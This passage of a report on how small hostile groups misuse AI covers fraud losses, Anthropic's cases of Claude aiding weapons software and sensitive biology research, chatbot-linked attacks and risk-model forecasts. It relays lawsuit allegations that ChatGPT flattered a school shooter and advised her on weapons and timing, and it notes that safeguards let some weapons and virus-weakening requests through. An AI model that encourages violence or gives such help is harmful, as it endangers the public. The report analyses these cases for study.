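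The 4.5-fold ratio is compatible with the FBI's mixed averages, because AI could greatly increase what an operation earns by letting it reach more victims, even if each victim loses no more than before. The dating-app network worked this way, running thousands of conversations at once.

News reports also quote a figure of $442 billion for fraud losses in 2025, which INTERPOL attributes to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. The figure covers all fraud, most of which may not involve AI. INTERPOL calls it "one estimate" and warns that under-reporting makes such losses hard to calculate.

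Large criminal organisations commit most of the costliest fraud. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and the FBI attributes these largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them. INTERPOL estimates that scam centres worldwide involve hundreds of thousands of people. If AI can do most of these people's work, a small crew could run a fraud that used to require a compound of captive workers. The crew would still have to receive and launder the money, and INTERPOL finds that criminal networks increasingly rely on specialists for this.

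### Weapons software

Anthropic describes six cases of conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Most involved defence researchers or suppliers to a state. The two most informative about small groups involved a cell of engineers in northern Yemen and a freelance team in Russia.

The Yemeni cell was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software, and ran several copies at once, with separate roles for writing, research and review. The cell test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, since within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they deployed a working weapon.

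Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The company has since introduced new filters for weapons work. It banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban may not have ended the project.

Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. Volz writes in the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen and were firing ballistic missiles years before Claude existed.

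If Volz is right, the cell may have had few members, but an armed movement could give them rockets, somewhere to launch them and protection from arrest. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the third tier of its scale, and a movement that governs territory has some of the resources of a state. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can replace some of the software staff in an existing weapons programme, but it is very little evidence of what the same engineers could do without that support in a country where the police were looking for them.

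The Russian team is closer to the usual picture of a small group. Anthropic believes it was a handful of freelancers who mixed civilian and military work, rather than a state body. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. In mid-May 2026 the team began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones designed to choose targets, including people, and strike them without human approval.

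The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto electronic boards. Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew. The freelancers had ties to a university with a federal research centre, and they claimed funding from Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify the funding. If the claim is true, they were closer to military contractors than to an independent cell.

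Both groups had the expertise and hardware for their projects before they used Claude. Like many of the hackers in Anthropic's report, they used it mainly for labour. Anthropic could see little of either project beyond the software. The cases provide no evidence that a novice could have used AI to start such a project, but they do suggest that a few competent engineers can now attempt one that would once have required a larger software team.

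### Biological research

Anthropic's five biological cases are harder to interpret because they may not have involved hostile actors. The company says the people involved were "working scientists" and does not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly to protect them.

| Subject | Setting | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Refused to help with a grant application, but later helped to edit research documents |
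| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible research institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A state-supported programme to develop medicines | Helped to catalogue and design molecules |
| Toxins | A national research programme | Helped with computer design and progress reports |

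All of this research could serve medicine. A scientist who understands how bird flu adapts to mammals may recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but the same knowledge might help someone create a dangerous strain. The application for orthopoxvirus research was explicitly about weakening a virus, and Claude's filters let it through.

The amount of help varied a great deal. Filters confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. Claude gave much more substantial help with the grant application, which it drafted in an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. But the scientists would still have needed permission and money, and would still have had to do the experiments.

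These cases are weak evidence about novices. The researchers had years of training, and most appear to have had institutions behind them. They already had much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a small group would lack, including practical skill and experienced colleagues. The cases are more relevant to Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which concerns well-resourced teams.

The list includes no novices, but that isn't reassuring either. Anthropic designed its biological filters mainly to keep novices away from information about known weapons, so some may have tried and been refused. The company also chose cases that illustrate difficult judgements, which would leave out beginners who openly ask for a weapon.

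Two outside experts who reviewed the findings before publication were more alarmed than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens.

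Both experts treat hostile intent as more certain than the published evidence allows. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, although he found a military institution's involvement concerning. The scientists' secrecy is also ambiguous, because Anthropic does not offer Claude where they worked, and even someone developing a vaccine would have had to hide their location to use it.

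But Weber's suspicion has a historical basis. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist can sincerely believe in a project's medical value and still be wrong about the institution's purpose. In the toxin case, the researcher also asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports, and a regional ban on Claude doesn't explain that request.

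Some news coverage made the pattern look worse than it was. In the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips wrote that Anthropic had identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. Anthropic itself reported that it found roughly 35 efforts associated with adversarial state institutions, and that most were ordinary civilian science.

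Weber and Anthropic both favor reserving the most advanced biological help for trusted researchers. This makes sense even if all five projects were innocent, because a filter based only on the science can't identify who will use the results. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

People who committed or planned physical attacks have also left records of conversations with AI. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. The Black Vault, summarising the police's review, reports that six other people were injured.

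Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, asking about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity (Carrier Management, 2025).

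The known facts support OpenAI's account better than the sheriff's, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in playing down its product's role. Livelsberger was a decorated soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and a search engine could have answered at least some of his questions. AI may have saved him time, but nothing in the public record suggests he would have failed without it.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports that the blast damaged buildings on several city blocks. Federal prosecutors cited records from an AI chat application that indicate he had researched explosives, according to The Blaze.

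Bartkus allegedly had human help as well. The US Department of Justice charged another man, Daniel Park, with sending him large quantities of chemicals for the bomb. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that Park also visited him for two weeks, and that Bartkus had done some of his research three days before Park arrived. If the allegations are true, Park provided materials and company that a chatbot could not have. People built bombs from written sources long before chatbots, as Breivik did in Norway, so the information was probably the easiest part to replace.

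Brobst, the analyst who thinks AI companies neglect conventional attacks, argues in Breaking Defense that information shouldn't be dismissed merely because it is public, since people are more likely to use it if it is easier to get, especially when they act alone or in small cells. He also reports that the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI among its supporters and trains some of them in person. The group mostly uses AI for propaganda, but some operatives have sought help with weapons. A study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram found that it used AI to plan attacks.

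His general point is reasonable, because someone who would give up after an evening of searching might persist with an AI assistant that keeps answering questions. RAND's hacking trial found hints of such an effect among novices. But neither Livelsberger nor Bartkus is a clear example, and Brobst does not show that AI made the Islamic State's or Boko Haram's attacks more successful.

### Encouragement and missed warnings

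A school shooting in Canada raises another possibility, that a chatbot can strengthen a person's wish to attack. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at a nearby school before killing herself.

Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. Their amended complaint, filed on 8 December, quotes conversations spanning more than a year. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised the shooter on weapons and the timing of the attack, wrote stories based on her violent fantasies, and told her that killing enough people would make her "infamous" and "worshipped".

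The plaintiffs chose these quotations, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US Constitution protects users' right to receive information and ideas.

The alleged flattery is more relevant to AI's effect than most of the practical advice. A reader can learn how weapons work from a manual or a search engine, but neither would respond to a lonely teenager's fantasies for months and promise her that she would have admirers. If ChatGPT did this, it may have affected her willingness to kill as well as her ability. Uplift trials can't detect such an effect because they use harmless volunteers.

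Even with the full conversations, it would be hard to separate the chatbot's influence from other causes. Van Rootselaar had mental health problems that had already brought police to her home several times. A woman in Washington state may also have encouraged her. US prosecutors have charged the woman with conspiracy, alleging that she talked to Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack.

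A case in Massachusetts is weaker evidence. In August 2026 prosecutors charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother, and said he had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). If so, the conversations may show what he was thinking, but they don't establish that he learned anything useful or became more determined. As more people confide in chatbots, police will find such conversations on more suspects' devices, even where AI made no difference to the crime.

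Such conversations can also give a company advance warning. OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the shooting, and the company closed it but did not tell the police. She opened another account and carried on. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's own investigators had urged it to report her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the authorities, and the company says it has improved how it assesses threats and detects repeat offenders.

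A report might have made a difference, because the local police already knew her and had once temporarily removed guns from the home. According to NPR, OpenAI's systems had flagged this account for "gun violence activity and planning". That category is much narrower than violent fiction, which OpenAI could not have reported in every case without overwhelming the police with false alarms.

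## Numerical risk models and expert forecasts

Published cases of misuse don't give reliable rates, so any figure for the overall danger is an estimate. Some researchers estimate how many people will attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do, then multiply the three. Others ask experts how likely a disaster is.

### The basic formula

Most numerical models use some version of this formula:

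Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt a fraud ten times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 10,000 attempts, 200 successes, and $10 million in losses. If AI raises all four numbers by 20%, 1,200 criminals make 12 attempts each, 2.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $60,000. Losses rise to $20.7 million, slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ = 2.07. A researcher who measured only one of the four numbers would see a rise of 20%.

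Errors in the estimates also multiply. If an analyst overestimates each of four numbers by a factor of two, the result is 16 times too high. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but this is less likely if all the estimates come from people who share assumptions.

The four numbers also affect each other. An attack that becomes easier may attract more people, and a series of successful attacks may prompt defenders to act. A model that changes one number and holds the others fixed leaves out both effects.

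Expected harm is an average over many imaginary years. A disaster that kills a million people once in a thousand years has the same expected harm as an accident that kills 1,000 people every year, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, measuring the harm in dollars. Six involve attackers in the first three tiers of RAND's scale. In these models, amateurs send phishing messages, individual professionals steal data or sell stolen logins, and larger gangs flood websites with traffic or attack companies with ransomware, with separate models for small and large companies. The other three cover espionage and the sabotage of infrastructure by states.

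For each attack, the researchers first estimated the annual losses without AI. To work out how each estimate would change as AI improved, they measured AI's ability with two sets of hacking tasks and asked how much an attacker would gain from a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

Nine cybersecurity experts answered this question for ransomware attacks on small companies. They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then revise the estimates. The process was slow and demanding, as the researchers had to approach 43 experts to get nine, and each of the nine had to provide 50 estimates with uncertainty ranges.

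For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, expected losses were higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Expected losses from phishing by amateurs increased the most. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four numbers in the formula accounted for most of the increase across the models.

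Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI might mislead or hinder these attackers, but part of the fall came from understating the losses from rare, very costly attacks. Suppose nine attacks out of ten cost $1 million each and the tenth costs $41 million, so the average is $5 million. A simulated expert that doubles the typical cost to $2 million but leaves out the expensive attack lowers the average to $2 million, even though it predicts more damage from a typical attack. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often lowered the average in this way by giving ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical.

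Human and simulated experts both assessed only one of the attacks. They largely agreed about the chance of success at each step, with an average difference of less than 6%. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences made the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk more than ten times as high in some cases. If the same gap exists for the other eight attacks, the models of those attacks greatly understate the effect of AI.

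The human experts were not always reliable either. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, since eight of the nine results come largely from the opinions of experts simulated by a single AI model. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond. These assumptions raise the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

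The general finding that AI increases most kinds of cybercrime is more believable, and later events support it. But the simulated experts never rated the number of attempts per attacker as the largest cause of an increase, on the grounds that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit attackers. Anthropic has since described a lone hacker with 42 targets, which suggests that this judgment was too cautious for at least some attackers.

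### A model of bioterrorism

In a 2025 report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Luca Righetti applies similar reasoning to a much rarer event. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He leaves out states, larger organisations and weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person.

His model starts with the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. It then estimates how many could make a virus under good laboratory conditions, how many of those would get past the police and other practical obstacles, and how many would want to try. Finally, it estimates the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of people it would kill.

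Righetti compares the present with a scenario in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, it helps such graduates write an attack plan that national security experts judge satisfactory. The table shows his main assumptions.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Others |
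|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

With these assumptions, about 89,000 people worldwide could carry out such a project today, and 981,000 could with AI. Righetti puts the current chance of an attack at about 1% a year and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about one in five. The annual risk of an epidemic is then 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it. The figures don't multiply exactly because they come from simulations that sample from the whole range of each estimate.

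In Righetti's simulations, the 90% range for annual risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The ranges overlap, so someone who accepts a high estimate of today's risk could believe it already exceeds Righetti's central estimate for the AI scenario.

In Righetti's model, AI increases the risk partly by leading more people to try. He doubles the share of people without a biology PhD who would make an attempt, reasoning that a project is more appealing when it is more likely to work. This is plausible, but a laboratory trial could not confirm it. He also finds that greater ability alone does limited damage. If AI raised science graduates' success rate to 10% and changed nothing else, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. They rise much faster if more people also become willing to try.

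Willingness is also the number with the least evidence. A rate of 0.03 per million means one science graduate in 33 million, and there have been far too few attacks to measure a rate that small. If the true rates were ten times as high for every group, the risk of an epidemic would be about ten times as high.

### Deaths per epidemic

Righetti's best-known result is that AI would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. The annual risk of an epidemic rises by 0.85 percentage points, so the result implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

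The model assumes a higher figure, an average of 2.5 million deaths with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The two figures differ because the headline totals are medians, the middle values of the simulated results. As in the ransomware example, a few extreme cases can pull an average far above the median. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, so Righetti's model implies more than 12,000 expected deaths.

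The average number of deaths per epidemic affects the total as much as the chance of an epidemic does. The next table keeps the rise in annual risk at 0.85 percentage points and changes only the deaths per epidemic, using averages Righetti took from historical studies and a survey.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Where the figure comes from | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Lowest average when epidemics with over 100 million deaths are left out | 3,400 |
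| 1.1 million | Highest average when those epidemics are left out | 9,400 |
| 1.4 million | Implied by the headline result | 12,000 |
| 2.5 million | Righetti's own assumption | 21,000 |
| 4.5 million | Highest average when those epidemics are included | 38,000 |

The result changes more than elevenfold, although nothing about AI or the attackers has changed. Righetti also consulted a study of twentieth-century influenza pandemics with an average of about 20 million deaths. Using that figure would widen the range further, giving 170,000 extra deaths a year.

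Most of the variation comes from whether the estimates include extremely large epidemics, which are rare in the historical record and may be a poor guide to deliberate ones. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with over 100 million deaths was much less likely than history suggests, which is a reason to prefer the smaller figures in the table. Even 3,400 expected deaths a year would represent a loss of about $30 billion by Righetti's method, which would justify considerable spending on prevention.

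Righetti also modelled AI that helps identify more dangerous viruses. The annual risk rises only a little further, from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

All of these results assume that AI passes tests no published trial has shown it passing. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with mid-2025 models did no better on the core tasks than novices with only internet access. Newer models would probably help more, but a ten-percentage-point increase in the success rate for a complete project would still be a large effect.

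Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) to review the model and supply their own numbers. Their median estimates were slightly lower than his, with annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. But they had read his reasoning in a draft before answering, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Some individual ranges did not overlap.

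### What biology experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question covered more possible causes than Righetti's model because it did not specify a lone attacker, but it required ten times as many deaths.

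The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of practical laboratory questions on which OpenAI's o3 outscored most specialists. Over ten years, these annual risks add up to about 3% and about 14%.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, this would mean the experts' own estimate of the risk is now 1.5%.

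There are good reasons to doubt that passing the test raised the risk fivefold in experts' minds. People who say they would be alarmed if AI passed a test in the 2030s may decide, when it passes in 2025, that the test mattered less than they thought. A later survey suggests that this happened. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar event after o3's result was known, and the median was again 0.3%. The participants were different and the event also included $1 trillion in damage, but some of a fivefold increase should still have appeared.

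The original survey also asked about safeguards. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and if companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen their orders. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous.

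These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase that AI causes over the original risk of 0.3%. This is probably the survey's most useful result, because it suggests that experts don't regard the danger as an unavoidable consequence of more capable AI. But the forecast assumes that leading models are closed, and open-weight models are now only months behind. DNA screening would still apply to people who use open models.

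The forecasts for biology are easier to compare in a table.

| Forecast | Event | Assumed AI ability | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths | 10-point rise in graduates who can make a virus, and better attack plans | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Matches the top virology team on a written test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
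| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Fivefold improvement in a laboratory trial | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The four estimates are close for such an uncertain subject, but they are not independent. Righetti used the institute's survey as evidence, the institute helped him recruit reviewers, and many of the participants probably know the same literature.

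### Forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

Active Site's trial allowed a rare check on some of these experts' beliefs, because Parry and colleagues had collected predictions before the result was known. Virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. There were only 17 virologists, so this is weak evidence that expertise makes people worse at such predictions, but it suggests that knowing how to do laboratory work is different from knowing how easily beginners will learn it.

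Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to match specialists on a written test, and they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Surveys that use test scores to estimate real danger can contain both errors.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a reasonable response because the trial was small and the models it tested were already ageing.

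The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues think this happened because the forecasters had seen the result and one another's predictions. But people often move towards a group's opinion whether or not it is right, so the narrower range doesn't show that the second forecasts were more accurate.

The forecasters also expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low, since newer models no longer give some of the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the 2025 trial. The forecasters said they would put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

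The forecasters thus expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to little more than double the risk. That makes sense if most of the risk comes from sources that AI would not affect in this way. For example, the question included accidental leaks and experts who already have the skills.

### Broader forecasts

Surveys about AI risk in general give much higher figures, mainly because they ask about more kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, or 12% assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The estimate covers states as well as small groups.

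The 21% is hard to interpret because catastrophe was defined as either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, a million deaths would equal nearly $9 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. One expert could answer 21% while thinking of a costly wave of hacking, and another could give the same answer while thinking of a pandemic.

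The same experts gave each of the 24 risks in the study at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with countermeasures. The format may partly explain these estimates. The experts had to divide their probability among five levels of severity, and few people put almost nothing in the top level when there are only five. The study describes its figures as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies.

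The wording of a question makes a similar difference to forecasts in biology. In late 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* listed a consensus forecast of a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030, or nearly 2% a year. That is several times the usual estimate for a human-caused epidemic, but the question also covered animal and plant diseases.

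The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey on smaller-scale harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%. The experts thought that such an event, if it occurs, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then.

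Small hostile groups may account for little of this danger. Participants most often expected the event to result from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

The survey's cybercrime forecast is more relevant to AI misuse. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it progressed rapidly. Many participants expected AI-enabled deception to be a main cause.

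Even with rapid progress in AI, the median expert forecast of $70 billion implies that losses will grow more slowly than they recently have. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 27% a year. Going from $21 billion to $70 billion in six years would require growth of about 22% a year. The experts may have assumed that defences would improve, or they may have been too cautious, as forecasters were about the virology test. But they gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more, which would require growth of about 28% a year.

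### Whether the numbers are guesswork

Many of the numbers in these models are guesses, as the researchers who made them largely admit. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A reader who sees only the median of 0.3% misses this disagreement and may take the figure for a measurement. Multiplying several such figures in a model can make the result look more scientific than the inputs.

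*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policy on AI and biology should rest on more precise threat models and carefully controlled experiments, and criticises assessments that lack theoretical or methodological rigour. Older work on terrorism gives another reason to be suspicious of risk models. Righetti notes that Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009) used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

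Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which they can't do if they speak only of "significant" or "low" risk. Decisions about whether to release a model also depend on guesses about attackers, even when nobody writes those guesses down.

Righetti's model, which is available online, can help with the dispute over tacit knowledge. Someone who agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would put the share of graduates who could make a virus with AI far below 11%, while Brent and McKelvey might put it higher. Each side can enter its figure into the model and see how much the estimated risk changes. They can also agree on a trial that would narrow the difference. If they disagree mainly about how many people want to start an epidemic, another laboratory trial won't settle the argument.

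This is a good defence of building the models, but it doesn't justify treating their totals as facts. Righetti's reviewers became less certain with each step. Their ranges spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of potential attackers, two for the risk of an epidemic, and three for deaths. A government that based its budget on 12,000 deaths a year would be relying on a figure that could reasonably be ten times too high or too low.

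A comparison between two results from the same model is more trustworthy than either result alone, because some errors cancel out. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts overestimated the number of people who want to cause an epidemic by a factor of ten, the risk in their scenario would be 0.125% without safeguards and 0.04% with them, instead of 1.25% and 0.4%. The safeguards would still cut the risk by about two-thirds. The errors don't cancel if the uncertain number changes between the two cases, as it does in Righetti's model, where AI makes more people willing to try.
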